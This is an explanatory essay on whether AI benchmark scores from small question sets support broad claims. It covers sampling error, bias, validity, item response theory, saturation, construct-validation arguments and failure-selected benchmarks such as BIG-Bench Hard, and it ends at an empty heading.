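# The validity of new AI benchmarks built from small samples

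## What a benchmark score is and how it can be wrong

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a rule for scoring the answers. Someone runs a model on the tasks, grades the results and publishes a score, usually a percentage, that readers can use to compare the model with other models or with people. Developers quote these scores when they release a model, and buyers and regulators rely on them too. Older benchmarks often took their questions from school and professional exams. Many newer ones are built by searching for questions on which models differ from one another or from people. The resulting set is often small, with a few dozen questions tried on a handful of models and perhaps ten human testers per task for comparison.

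People hope to learn much more from a benchmark score than how well a model answered the test questions. Epoch AI, a research group that runs and collects benchmarks, published *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026). The questions include whether AI can do a person's job, and whether a general capability factor, comparable to IQ in humans, explains why scores on different tests rise together. Answering such broad questions from results on a few dozen test questions takes several steps, and each step can introduce errors.

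### From construct to claim

Nobody can observe scientific reasoning directly, so the makers of a benchmark pick something they can observe and treat it as a sign of the ability. Measurement specialists call the hidden ability the construct. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, divides the measurement process into a phenomenon (its name for the construct), a task, a metric and a claim. In GSM8K, for example, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the answer key.

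GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, is a fuller example because so many people have run it. Its construct is roughly graduate-level scientific reasoning that a clever outsider cannot replace with a web search. Wolfe's *The Anatomy of an LLM Benchmark* describes how the makers turned this construct into questions. Sixty-one people who held or were studying for PhDs in biology, physics or chemistry wrote the questions from scratch, with four options each. An expert in the same field answered each question and suggested changes, and a second expert answered it after the writer had revised it. Then three people from other fields tried it with free use of the web, spending more than half an hour on average. The Diamond set consists of the questions that both experts and at most one of the three outsiders answered correctly.

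One of these questions asks which of four energy differences would let an observer tell apart two quantum states with lifetimes of 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds. A short lifetime makes a state's energy uncertain. For a lifetime of 10⁻⁹ seconds, the uncertainty is a little under 10⁻⁶ electronvolts, and only one option, 10⁻⁴ electronvolts, is larger than that.

*GPQA* in Inspect Evals, a public library of benchmark code, prompts the model to reply with the word "ANSWER" and a letter. The software checks the letter against the answer key and averages the results over all the questions. In a run from December 2025, GPT-5.1 scored 65.2%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 71.7% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 92.9%.

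The claim that Gemini 3 Pro got about 93% of these questions right in this run needs little defence. To claim that it is better at graduate-level science than people with PhDs, we would also have to show that the 198 questions represent graduate-level science, that the experts who tried them represent people with PhDs, and that a second run would give much the same score.

### The four samples

The Stanford textbook *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) describes the result of every evaluation as a table. Each row is a respondent (whoever takes the test), and each column is an item (a question or task with its own score). In tests where a model acts on a computer, the respondent is the model plus its harness, the software that presents the tasks and carries out the model's actions, because a better harness can raise the same model's score. The tables vary in size and can have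 far more items than respondents. Truong and Koyejo's data cover 48 models and 12,257 items for the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, and 14 respondents and 812 items for WebArena, a test of web navigation.

A benchmark claim depends on four samples: the questions, the models tested, the people who supply the human baseline (the result that models are compared against), and the repeated runs of each model. Runs vary because a model normally picks its words partly at random. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, each tested by two experts and three people from outside the field. Vals AI, a company that tests models, has 138 entries on its *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard, some of them the same model under different settings. Inspect Evals reports one run per model, while Epoch AI does 16 for most models.

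Any of the four can be too small, and having more of one does not make up for a shortage of another. If GPQA Diamond had 2,000 questions written by the same procedure, two experts would still have tested each one. Testing a thousand models on a 30-problem mathematics contest would show in detail how models vary, but would add no information about problems outside the contest.

The human accuracy figure also shows how easily the samples can be confused. *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, from another testing company, Artificial Analysis, gives 65% as the experts' accuracy on the 198 questions, but the abstract that Wolfe quotes gives 65% for the main set of 448. Inspect Evals cites 65% in its introduction and 69.7% beside its results. Whether a model scoring 67% outperforms the experts therefore depends on which figure is used.

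### Random error and the standard error

Suppose the questions in a benchmark are a random draw from a very large pool of similar ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this way of thinking, and it gives a direct answer to how far a score might move if the makers had happened to write different questions. For a score p (as a proportion) on n items that a grader marks right or wrong, the standard error is

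SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

About 95% of the time, a model's score on the sampled items falls within 1.96 standard errors of its score on the whole pool. If a model scores 70% on 30 items, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 30) = 0.084. The margin is therefore about ±16 points, and the model's accuracy on the pool could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 86%. With the same score on 1,000 items, the margin is about ±3 points. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of items, halving the margin takes four times as many items.

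Current benchmarks cover almost all of this range. The sizes below come from Artificial Analysis, and the margins come from applying the formula to a score of 70%.

| Benchmark | What the items are | Items | 95% margin at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | contest mathematics problems | 30 | ±16.4 points |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | complex jobs in a computer terminal | 66 | ±11.1 points |
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science questions | 198 | ±6.4 points |
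| Humanity's Last Exam | expert-written academic questions | 2,500 | ±1.8 points |
| MMLU-Pro | questions in 14 subject areas | about 12,000 | ±0.8 points |

The same formula reproduces the standard errors that Inspect Evals reports with its scores, such as 3.4 points for GPT-5.1. Such figures are still uncommon. Bean and colleagues found uncertainty estimates or statistical tests in only 16% of the benchmarks they reviewed.

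The formula tends to make a small benchmark look more precise than it is, for two reasons. First, it assumes that the items are independent. When several questions depend on one reading passage, a model that misreads the passage misses them all, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* found cases where accounting for such clusters more than tripled the standard error. Second, the formula relies on the central limit theorem, the result that averages of many draws follow a bell curve, and 30 items may be too few for it to hold. The formula gives a model with 29 of 30 right a score of 97% ± 6 points, a range that extends to 103%, and gives a model with all 30 right a margin of zero. For this reason, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against using the usual error bars for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred items.

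Running a model repeatedly on the same questions reduces only part of the uncertainty in its score. The variance of its answers has one part that lies between questions, because some are harder for the model than others, and another that lies between runs on the same question. If q is the first part and r is the second, the standard error over n questions with k runs each is √(q/n + r/(nk)), so extra runs shrink only the term with r in it. In the earlier example of a model scoring 70% on 30 items, if we assume for illustration that two thirds of the variance lies between questions, the margin of error is ±16 points with one run, ±14 with 16 runs, and ±13 with a million.

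The uncertainty in a benchmark score depends on what the score is used to claim. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 publication from the US standards agency, separates benchmark accuracy, meaning performance on the benchmark's exact questions, from generalized accuracy, meaning performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Most leaderboard readers probably care about generalized accuracy. It has a wider margin of error because the choice of questions adds uncertainty. Benchmark accuracy has no such uncertainty, and more runs can make the estimate as precise as needed. In an analysis of 22 models, NIST notes that some pairs may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy on GPQA Diamond but not in generalized accuracy.

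### Bias

Random error raises scores as often as it lowers them, so it shrinks as the sample grows. Bias shifts scores in the same direction every time, and adding questions under the same conditions does not reduce it. For example, GPT-5.1 scored 86.6% on GPQA Diamond on Vals AI's leaderboard but 65.2% in Inspect Evals' run. The gap is more than six standard errors, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The model probably reasoned more before answering in Vals AI's run, which recorded about 8,400 tokens (word fragments) per question, while Inspect Evals' entire run took just over two minutes. The order of the models also changes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 leads GPT-5.1 by 6.5 points in the Inspect Evals results, but its version with extended reasoning trails by 5 points on Vals AI's leaderboard.

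Answer formats can also distort scores. Epoch AI found that a few older models scored between 13% and 15% on GPQA Diamond, below the 25% expected from blind guessing, because they did not put their answers in the required form. Answer keys can also be wrong. Wolfe reports that an audit of MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro, estimated that 6.49% of its questions contain errors, with problems in 57% of the virology questions. Adding questions from the same sources would presumably add errors at about the same rate.

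### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how far scores or rankings stay the same when the items, runs or graders change. Truong and Koyejo use the classical definition, which treats each observed score as a true score plus random error and takes reliability to be the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from the true ones:

reliability = variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + variance of error)

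Longer tests are more reliable. For example, a 50-item benchmark with a reliability of 0.80 would reach 0.89 with 100 items of the same kind. Reliability also depends on which models are tested, even when the questions stay the same. Suppose the random error has a standard deviation of 3 points. Among a mixed group of models whose true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, reliability is 100/109, or 0.92. Among leading models whose true scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, it is 4/13, or 0.31.

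A thermometer that always reads two degrees too high is perfectly reliable. Truong and Koyejo give a similar example from AI, a coding benchmark with a reliability of 0.95 whose makers took the items from a popular tutorial site. The models with the best scores turn out to be those that had the site in their training data, so the benchmark consistently measures memory. Validity is whether scores measure what people take them to measure, and specialists divide the evidence for it into several kinds. Most of the examples here are Truong and Koyejo's.

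- Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports claims about the construct. The tutorial-site benchmark lacks it, since a high score there is poor evidence of coding ability.
- Content validity is how well the items cover all the important parts of the construct. A "reasoning" benchmark that consists only of arithmetic word problems leaves out causal, spatial and analogical reasoning.
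- Convergent validity means that scores agree with other tests of the same construct. Models that do well on GSM8K should also tend to do well on MATH, a set of competition problems.
- Discriminant validity means that scores agree less with tests of different constructs. If GSM8K scores tracked a test of everyday common sense as closely as they tracked MATH, "mathematical reasoning" would be a doubtful name for what they measure.
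- Criterion validity is how well scores predict an outcome outside the test, such as how useful a coding assistant turns out to be to working developers.
- External validity is how well results carry over to other conditions. A model with 95% on textbook medical questions may do much worse with the incomplete and ambiguous information of a clinic.
- Face validity is whether a test looks, on first inspection, like a test of its construct. GPQA Diamond has it, because its questions look like hard science questions.
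- Consequential validity concerns the effects of using the scores. If regulators rely on a safety benchmark and developers tune their models to it, scores can rise while the dangers stay where they were.

Truong and Koyejo treat validity as a property of the inference drawn from the scores rather than of the benchmark. The same scores can therefore support "model A beat model B on these 500 questions" without supporting "model A reasons better than model B".

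### Item response theory

A percentage treats every item alike, although some items are harder than others and some separate strong models from weak ones much more sharply. Item response theory (IRT), which grew up around human exams, estimates these properties together with the ability of the respondents. In its two-parameter form, the probability that a respondent answers an item correctly is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

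Here θ is the respondent's ability and b is the item's difficulty, both on the same scale. When they are equal, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. The discrimination a sets how steeply the chance rises as ability passes difficulty. Take an item with b = 0 and two models with abilities of 1 and −1. With a = 1, the stronger model has a 73% chance and the weaker one 27%. With a = 2 the chances are 88% and 12%, and one answer from each model tells a tester far more about which is better. With a = 0.3 they are 57% and 43%, and the item is not much use for ranking. (The model lets the chance fall to zero for very weak respondents. On a four-option test it should stop near 25%, and a three-parameter version adds such a floor.)

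The equation gives each respondent a single θ, which makes the strong assumption that a model with higher ability has a better chance on every item. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, compared OpenBuddy and Smaug, two models whose totals on a reasoning benchmark differ by seven correct answers out of 5,761. OpenBuddy does better on questions about the order of adjectives, and Smaug does better on logical deduction with three objects. A single number per model, whether a θ or a percentage, cannot show this difference.

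### Saturation

IRT also explains why old benchmarks stop being informative. Two strong models, with abilities of 4 and 5, have 98.2% and 99.3% chances of correctly answering an item with b = 0 and a = 1, so it would take a great many such items to tell them apart. If b were 4.5 instead, their chances would be 38% and 62%.

A benchmark is saturated when the leading models score so high that it no longer separates them. GPQA Diamond is saturated. Artificial Analysis reports a score of 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra, and Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models. As of September 2026, the top five models on Vals AI's list scored between 93.9% and 95.5%. The difference between first and fifth is 1.6 points, which is smaller than its standard error of about 2.3 points, calculated with the formula by treating the two scores as independent.

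*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and score near the highest the benchmark seems to allow. If the models are indistinguishable but not near that limit, the paper calls this stagnation, which a new kind of model may end. Its saturation index runs from 0 to 1 and equals exp(−(d/s)²), where d is the gap between the first and fifth models' scores and s is the standard error of that gap. Of the 60 language benchmarks examined, 29 scored 0.7 or higher, which the paper labels high or very high saturation.

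That count deserves some caution because Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of items with its square root when they calculate the standard error. They do this to keep a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the results, but it means that GPQA Diamond's 198 items count as about 14. With Vals AI's scores, the index for GPQA Diamond is then 0.97, in the highest band. With the ordinary standard error, it is 0.64, in the "moderate" band. Akhtar and colleagues tested the effect of this choice on all 60 benchmarks. The order from most to least saturated hardly changed (rank correlation 0.92), but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band.

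## The view that a benchmark must be shown to measure what it names

On one view, anyone who names a benchmark after an ability should provide evidence that its scores reflect that ability. Having many questions, narrow error margins and a clear gap between strong and weak models all help, but none of them shows what the test measures. Much of this view comes from psychology, where researchers faced the same problem with tests of anxiety and intelligence.

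### The argument from psychology

In the early 1950s, a committee of the American Psychological Association worked out what researchers should investigate about a test before they publish it. Its main innovation was the idea of construct validity, which Cronbach and Meehl (1955) then explained at length in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*.

Some tests don't need construct validation. If skill at moving blocks predicts good factory work, an employer can use a block test without caring what it measures. A teacher can test spelling with a sample of words from the term's list. Anxiety and creativity are harder to test. No single outcome settles whether a person is creative, and nobody has a complete list of creative acts to sample from. The tester then has to say how the construct relates to other things, derive predictions from those relations, and check the predictions. Cronbach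 and Meehl call this set of relations a nomological network, and they require that some of the relations involve things people can observe.

Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. (A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no linear relation.) If the tester claims only to predict sweating, that correlation is enough. If the tester claims to measure proneness to anxiety, a sceptic can answer that the test may measure academic ambition instead. Cronbach and Meehl therefore add that the scores correlate 0.45 with other students' ratings of how tense a person is, 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, and almost not at all with social class or career goals. The last result is the strongest evidence against the ambition explanation,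 because ambitious students should have different career goals from less ambitious ones.

Cronbach and Meehl argue that a construct as vague as intelligence is an acceptable place to start, as long as it yields predictions that could fail. They use the thermometer as an example. People first judged temperature by touch, and they came to trust mercury columns partly because the readings roughly agreed with touch. The columns then gave more regular results, such as steadier melting points, and eventually replaced touch as the way to measure temperature. Cronbach and Meehl also write that "rationalization is not construct validation", meaning that a plausible story without data is not an acceptable defense of a test.

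Raji, Bender and colleagues, in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), applied this demand to AI benchmarks that claim to measure general abilities. The title comes from a children's book in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum that supposedly contains everything. Its rooms include "The Carrot Room" and "The Tall Hall", and the door marked "Everything Else" leads outside. Raji and colleagues see the same mistake, presenting a limited collection as complete, in GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), a set of English-language tasks. Its makers collected 30 proposals through an informal survey of colleagues and filtered them largely on practical grounds, such as licences and whether models still had room to improve. The resulting tasks do not map out the skills needed to understand a language. ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that its creators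 described as the most comprehensive coverage of the image world, took its categories from a dictionary database that other researchers had built for another purpose. About 45% of the images in its 2011 version came from the United States, and about 1% each from China and India.

Raji and colleagues conclude that no finite dataset can stand for a general ability, and that adding more tasks would not change this. Finiteness alone does not prove their conclusion. A poll of a thousand voters can represent a country because pollsters know which population they are sampling. The stronger part of their argument is that nobody has defined the population of tasks that make up "language understanding", so nobody can say whether GLUE is a fair sample of it. Companies still drew large conclusions from such tests. In January 2021, for example, Microsoft described its model's result on SuperGLUE, GLUE's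 successor, as a milestone toward general AI. Raji and colleagues recommend using benchmarks only for concrete tasks with a clear scope, and exploring broader abilities with other methods, such as error analysis and systematic test suites.

Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) give a more permissive version of this view in *Measurement to Meaning*. They require more evidence the further a claim is from what was tested. A model's success on International Mathematical Olympiad problems is reasonable evidence that it can solve textbook linear algebra questions, but much weaker evidence of human-level mathematical reasoning.

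### A validation argument for a planning test

Suppose a small team releases Plan-40, a benchmark of 40 items, and claims that it measures planning. Each item describes a situation, a goal and some limits, and the model must list steps that reach the goal within those limits. A program checks whether they do. The benchmark and all the results below are invented.

The team defines planning as choosing and ordering actions, before carrying them out, to reach a goal within stated limits. The definition excludes factual knowledge of the setting and skill in carrying out the plan. It also implies that each item should require some looking ahead, which the team can check with a simple program that always takes whichever next step looks best. If that program solves 25 of the 40 items, most of the test does not require planning as the team defines it. The benchmark's users also have to share the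 definition. Cronbach and Meehl imagine two people who study aggressiveness, one who uses the term for open assault and another who also includes repressed hostility. The same evidence can lead them to opposite conclusions about whether a test measures aggressiveness.

To sample the content, the team lists four settings (travel, cooking, building work and staff rosters) and five demands (steps that depend on each other, shared resources, deadlines, conflicting goals, and circumstances that change midway). It writes many candidate items for each of the 20 combinations and draws two at random from each. If specialists then point out that Plan-40 has no items with uncertain outcomes, the team must add some or narrow its claim. A second set of 40 items, drawn in the same way, should put the models in much the same order. If the order changes by more than chance would explain, the first 40 were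 too few or too uneven to represent the range. Even if the sample passes these checks, its small size limits what the team can report, because each demand has only eight items. A score of 70% on the deadline items, for example, has a margin of error of roughly ±32 points.

Plan-40 accepts answers only as a list in a strict computer-readable format. To find out how much this irrelevant demand affects scores, the team also lets models answer in ordinary prose and has people grade the plans. Suppose model A gets 22 items right in the strict format and 31 in prose, while model B gets 26 right in both. The strict version ranks B first because A is bad at formatting, so the team should drop that version or stop calling its score a planning score. The team can also rename the people and places in each item. A sharp fall in scores would suggest that models had been recalling familiar puzzles.

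Next, the team tests convergence and divergence by comparing scores across 30 models. Plan-40 scores should correlate with scores on other planning tests, preferably ones in a different format, since a shared format can itself produce a correlation. They should correlate less with scores on a vocabulary test. Cronbach and Meehl show how to turn such correlations into rough limits by squaring them, which gives the share of variance that two measures have in common. A correlation of 0.60 with another planning test suggests that at least 36% of the reliable variance in Plan-40 scores comes from planning. If planning by definition has nothing to do with vocabulary, a correlation of 0.40 with the vocabulary test means that at least 16% comes from something else. Planning then accounts for between 36% and 84% of the reliable variance.

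Now suppose the two correlations are 0.85 and 0.84, which could easily happen with AI models, since a model that is better at one thing is often better at many. The same arithmetic gives planning a minimum share of 72% and a maximum of 29%. Both cannot be right, so much of the agreement between the two planning tests must come from something other than planning, such as the models' size or the amount of training they had. The team would have shown that Plan-40 picks out good models, but would have no evidence yet that it measures planning. (Factor analysis, which looks for common dimensions behind many scores, extends this check to whole batteries of tests.)

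An experiment can provide evidence that correlations cannot. Cronbach and Meehl mention a maze test on which patients did worse after brain operations, although their scores on conventional verbal tests held up. Porteus, who invented the maze test, argued from this that it was the better measure of planfulness. The Plan-40 team could limit how much reasoning text a model can write before answering. If the benchmark measures planning, planning scores should fall and vocabulary scores should barely change. If both fall equally, or neither falls, the team loses one of its better arguments that the benchmark measures planning.

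Finally, to test whether Plan-40 predicts an outside outcome, the team asks ten models to schedule 200 real office moves and counts the schedules that a coordinator can use without corrections. Before seeing the results, the team writes down how it expects the models to rank. Plan-40 needs to predict the actual ranking better than a general knowledge test does, or a buyer has no reason to prefer it.

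Cronbach and Meehl give three possible explanations for a failed prediction: the test does not measure the construct, the theory behind the prediction is wrong, or the study was a poor one. The theory might be wrong, for example, because office moves depend more on knowing the local lifts and loading bays than on planning. The team may revise its theory, but it must then check the new version against fresh data before claiming that the test measures the construct, since anyone can adjust a theory to fit results they have already seen.

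### What benchmark makers do

Few published benchmarks come with an argument this complete. Bean and colleagues began their review with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, covering 2018 to 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, a language model screened them down to 522, and people chose 445 of those. Twenty-nine experts answered a fixed set of questions about the papers, each of which usually had one main reviewer.

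| What the paper contains | Share of 445 papers |
|---|---|
| A definition of the phenomenon | 78.2% |
| Convenience sampling of items, at least in part | 39.3% |
| Random sampling of items, at least in part | 17.1% |
| Evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Comparison with benchmarks of similar phenomena | 35.2% |
| Comparison with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

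The reviewers judged 47.8% of the definitions that papers gave to be contested, so only about 41% of all the papers had a definition that most researchers would accept. Convenience sampling, which means taking items from whatever dataset is at hand, was the only sampling method in 12.3% of the papers and one of several in another 27.0%. Together these make 39.3%, although the review's own recommendations give the total as 27.0%.

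Some of these figures depend heavily on judgement. Two reviewers independently assessed 46 randomly chosen papers, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. For a yes-or-no question, that is equivalent to giving the same answer about 76% of the time. The figure for validity evidence is also generous, because it includes papers that merely argued that their design was realistic, whereas Cronbach and Meehl wanted data. The 35.2% that compared their benchmark with similar ones is probably closer to the share that attempted anything like the convergence step for Plan-40.

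Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Benchmark makers should define the phenomenon, keep unrelated demands out of the score, sample items that represent the whole task, and explain why the result is valid. They should also disclose the limits of any data they reuse, check whether models have seen the items in training, report uncertainty, and study models' errors. The review uses AIME, a mathematics contest that bans calculators, to show why the source of the items matters. AIME problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so success on them does not predict success with larger numbers.

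The review applies its checklist to GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, with mostly favourable results. The makers wrote new questions, said what they were testing and reported results over several runs. But they did not analyse errors or hold back any questions. Models have since done markedly worse on newly written questions of the same kind, which suggests that the models had seen the originals. Bean and colleagues accept GSM8K as a test of grade-school mathematics but doubt that it tests logical reasoning.

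It is unclear whether practice has improved since 2024. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *Position* that the construct validity of many benchmarks "has yet to improve", but they rely on earlier reviews, including Bean and colleagues', rather than a new count. They give an example of bad habits persisting. By 2023, RealToxicityPrompts, a test of whether models produce offensive text, could no longer distinguish between several versions of GPT, but safety researchers still used it widely after 2024.

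Their remedy is for benchmark makers to publish how each model answered each question. Developers of educational tests routinely try out their items on a representative sample and examine each one before using it. An item that strong respondents miss more often than weak ones may have a wrong answer in the key, and an average score hides this. Jiang and colleagues have started a public collection of item-level data, called OpenEval. With item-level results for Plan-40, an outsider could remove the cooking items and see whether the ranking changed. But the data could not supply a missing definition or an outside outcome, and publishing the questions along with the answers makes them more likely to end up in training data. Makers could reduce that risk by releasing the results under item numbers and keeping some of the questions private.

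### The claim that reliable rankings are enough

Many machine-learning researchers hold benchmarks to a lower standard. They want to know which of two methods is better, so they need a benchmark to rank the methods correctly and can leave "visual understanding" undefined. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt investigates in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2026) why benchmarks have driven progress even though researchers break the statistical rule that test data should stay locked away. Hardt finds that the main scientific contribution of benchmarks is to rank models rather than to evaluate any one model.

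Hardt sets out the evidence in a preview of the book on the website of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. Models rank in largely the same order on ImageNet as on CIFAR-10, a much smaller set of tiny images in ten categories. Researchers also built ImageNot, a set of noisy web images that resembles ImageNet only in size. When they trained the main model designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the ranking was the same. But accuracy does not carry over even between similar datasets. If the ranking holds across such different datasets, a long argument about what ImageNet measures looks unnecessary to an engineer choosing a design.

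Hardt does not think this stability extends to today's language models, for two reasons. First, developers train their models on different and mostly undisclosed data, so a worse model may have been trained more for the test. Second, popular benchmarks combine many tasks into one ranking, which creates the same problems as combining votes in an election. If model A beats model B on two tasks and loses on a third, A's average rank is 1.33 and B's is 1.67. If two weaker models are then added that trail both on the first two tasks but finish between B and A on the third, A's average rank becomes 2 and B's is still 1.67. B now leads, although neither model's answers have changed. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), an interview with Hardt, describes him as believing that benchmarks are fundamentally broken but can be fixed.

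His group proposes correcting for unequal preparation by giving every model the same practice before the test. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2025) reports that existing benchmarks rank models in contradictory ways even when they aim at similar skills, and that shared practice brings the rankings closer together. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) gets a similar result without a separate set of training questions. After each model had adapted to the test task, the rankings on GSM8K and MathQA, another set of mathematics problems, agreed much better. These results support the validity camp, since they suggest that the original scores partly measured familiarity with the test. With this fix, however, the ranking shows how good models are after equal practice, while someone who buys a model usually wants to know how good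 it is as sold.

The validity camp accepts much of Hardt's evidence. Koyejo, in *Compass and certificate*, cites a 2019 experiment in which researchers built a new test set for ImageNet. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the order of the models hardly changed. Koyejo takes this as proof that a benchmark can rank models correctly even when its absolute scores are unreliable, but not that benchmarks generally do. Claims about the models' order, their absolute performance and the construct being measured each need their own evidence. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) likewise argues that researchers should state the assumptions they make when they draw a wider scientific claim from a benchmark score.

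The ImageNot result can count against reading a ranking as a measure of the named ability. If a noisy collection of web images gives the same order as ImageNet, the order probably reflects how well each design learns from images of almost any kind. That is useful to an engineer choosing a design, but it is poor evidence about any particular visual skill. Plan-40 would have the same problem if its ranking matched that of the vocabulary test. Even if the ranking were stable, it would be wrong to describe the top model as "better at planning".

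Validity matters more to some users of a score than to others. Koyejo cites interviews in which academics found public benchmarks suitable for tracking research, while people in product and policy work often found them inadequate for real decisions. A developer who misreads a benchmark may waste a training run, and a company that distrusts one can try the model on a small scale first. Regulators often have to decide before anyone uses the system, and developers have a reason to train toward any score named in the rules. Salaudeen and colleagues note that Article 51 of the EU's AI Act already refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk. Regulators cannot determine which models pose such a risk from a reliable ranking alone, because even the lowest-ranked model may be dangerous.

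## The view that good tests are built where models fail

Once a benchmark is saturated, it no longer helps in comparing the best models, even if it measures exactly the ability it is named for. Many benchmark makers therefore build new tests from questions that current models get wrong, or from tasks on which models do worse than people.

### Why easy questions stop helping

*What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021) describes how this problem appeared early in language research. In 2019 the makers of SuperGLUE asked other researchers to submit tasks. They had to leave out most of the submissions because BERT, a 2018 language model, already matched or beat a majority vote of human crowdworkers on them. BERT still had clear room to improve on eight tasks, but newer models had effectively saturated all eight by 2021.

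When questions are easy, a test also needs more of them to detect an improvement. Removing one twentieth of a model's errors raises a score of 80% to 81%, but a score of 98% only to 98.1%. By the standard-error formula, detecting the second gain takes about 12 times as many questions as detecting the first, though Bowman and Dahl put the increase at about a hundredfold. With harder questions, a test of moderate size is enough to detect such an improvement.

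"Dynabench: Rethinking Benchmarking in NLP", which describes a platform where people write questions to fool a model, adds that ordinary datasets contain artifacts, meaning accidental clues to the answer. If most of the false statements in a dataset contain the word "not", a model can score well by looking for that word. When a model has failed a question, such clues evidently did not give it the answer.

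### Ways of selecting for failure

The most direct method is to rewrite a question until a model gets it wrong. A writer might begin with "Ann is older than Bo, and Bo is older than Cy. Who is youngest?" The model answers correctly, so the writer tries "Ann is older than Bo. Cy was born after Bo but before Dee. Who is youngest?" If the model answers Cy and other people confirm that the right answer is Dee, the question goes into the benchmark.

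A failure filter works on questions that already exist. The makers collect a large pool of candidates, run a panel of models on them, and drop the questions that too many of the models answer correctly. People then have to check the remaining questions, because every model also fails a question whose answer key is wrong. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (Li, 2026) mentions a variant in which the makers keep the question and replace the wrong options that a model can detect.

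Other benchmark makers compare models with people. Some give both the same tasks and keep those on which the models do worse. Others think of something that is easy for people but hard for models, write new tasks of that kind, and test both groups to confirm the difference.

The rule for choosing questions matters a great deal. In an invented example, four models and a group of people answer six questions. One benchmark maker keeps only the questions that all four models fail. Another keeps the questions that a larger share of the people than of the models answer correctly.

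| Question | A | B | C | D | Models right | People right | Kept if all models fail | Kept if people do better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 100% | 90% | no | no |
| 2 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | 75% | 90% | no | yes |
| 3 | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | 25% | 80% | no | yes |
| 4 | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | 0% | 90% | yes | yes |
| 5 | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | 0% | 0% | yes | no |
| 6 | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | 50% | 30% | no | no |

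Only question 4 passes both rules. Nobody in the group could answer question 5, perhaps because it requires specialist knowledge. It would suit a test of expertise, but it can't help find abilities that ordinary people have and machines lack. In a made-up example, Li uses a looser panel rule that keeps questions fewer than half of the models get right. Here it would keep questions 3, 4 and 5.

Model A answers four of the six questions correctly, B three, C two and D one. The new test consists of the two questions that all the models failed, so it cannot rank the models used to build it and can only become informative when other models take it.

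The new test also contains no evidence that all four models can do question 1. Partly for this reason, Bowman and Dahl reject the remedy, though they accept much of the complaint about easy tests. They argue that collecting failures is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark, since it can remove skills that the task requires but the reference model has already mastered. Li adds that a filter can put the panel's models at a disadvantage against models outside the panel.

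### BIG-Bench Hard

BIG-Bench Hard is the best-known benchmark of tasks on which models trailed people. Suzgun and colleagues introduced it in *Challenging BIG-Bench Tasks and Whether Chain-of-Thought Can Solve Them* (2022). They began with 209 tasks from BIG-bench, a collection contributed by hundreds of researchers. They removed tasks with too many subtasks, too few examples, no human scores, or answers that software could not mark as right or wrong, which left 78. On 36 of these, the best published model scored below the average human rater. Suzgun and colleagues set aside 13 of the 36 as too hard for their study, and the other 23, with 6,511 questions, became the benchmark.

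In one BIG-Bench Hard task, a model must work out who holds which object after a series of swaps. In another, it must pick the sarcastic sentence from a pair. Many of the tasks take several steps of reasoning, and people came to use the benchmark as a general test of reasoning. The selection rule does not support that use, because tasks were included when models did worse on them than people, and nobody had first listed the kinds of reasoning the test should cover.

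The average human rater scored 67.7% on the 23 tasks, and the best earlier model result was 50.9%. Part of that gap came from how earlier researchers had prompted the models. When Suzgun and colleagues showed Codex, an OpenAI model, a few worked examples with the reasoning written out, it scored 73.9% and beat the average rater on 17 tasks. In 2024 Anthropic reported 93.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the next year a Google DeepMind team created BIG-Bench Extra Hard, which replaced every task with a harder one.

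### Humanity's Last Exam

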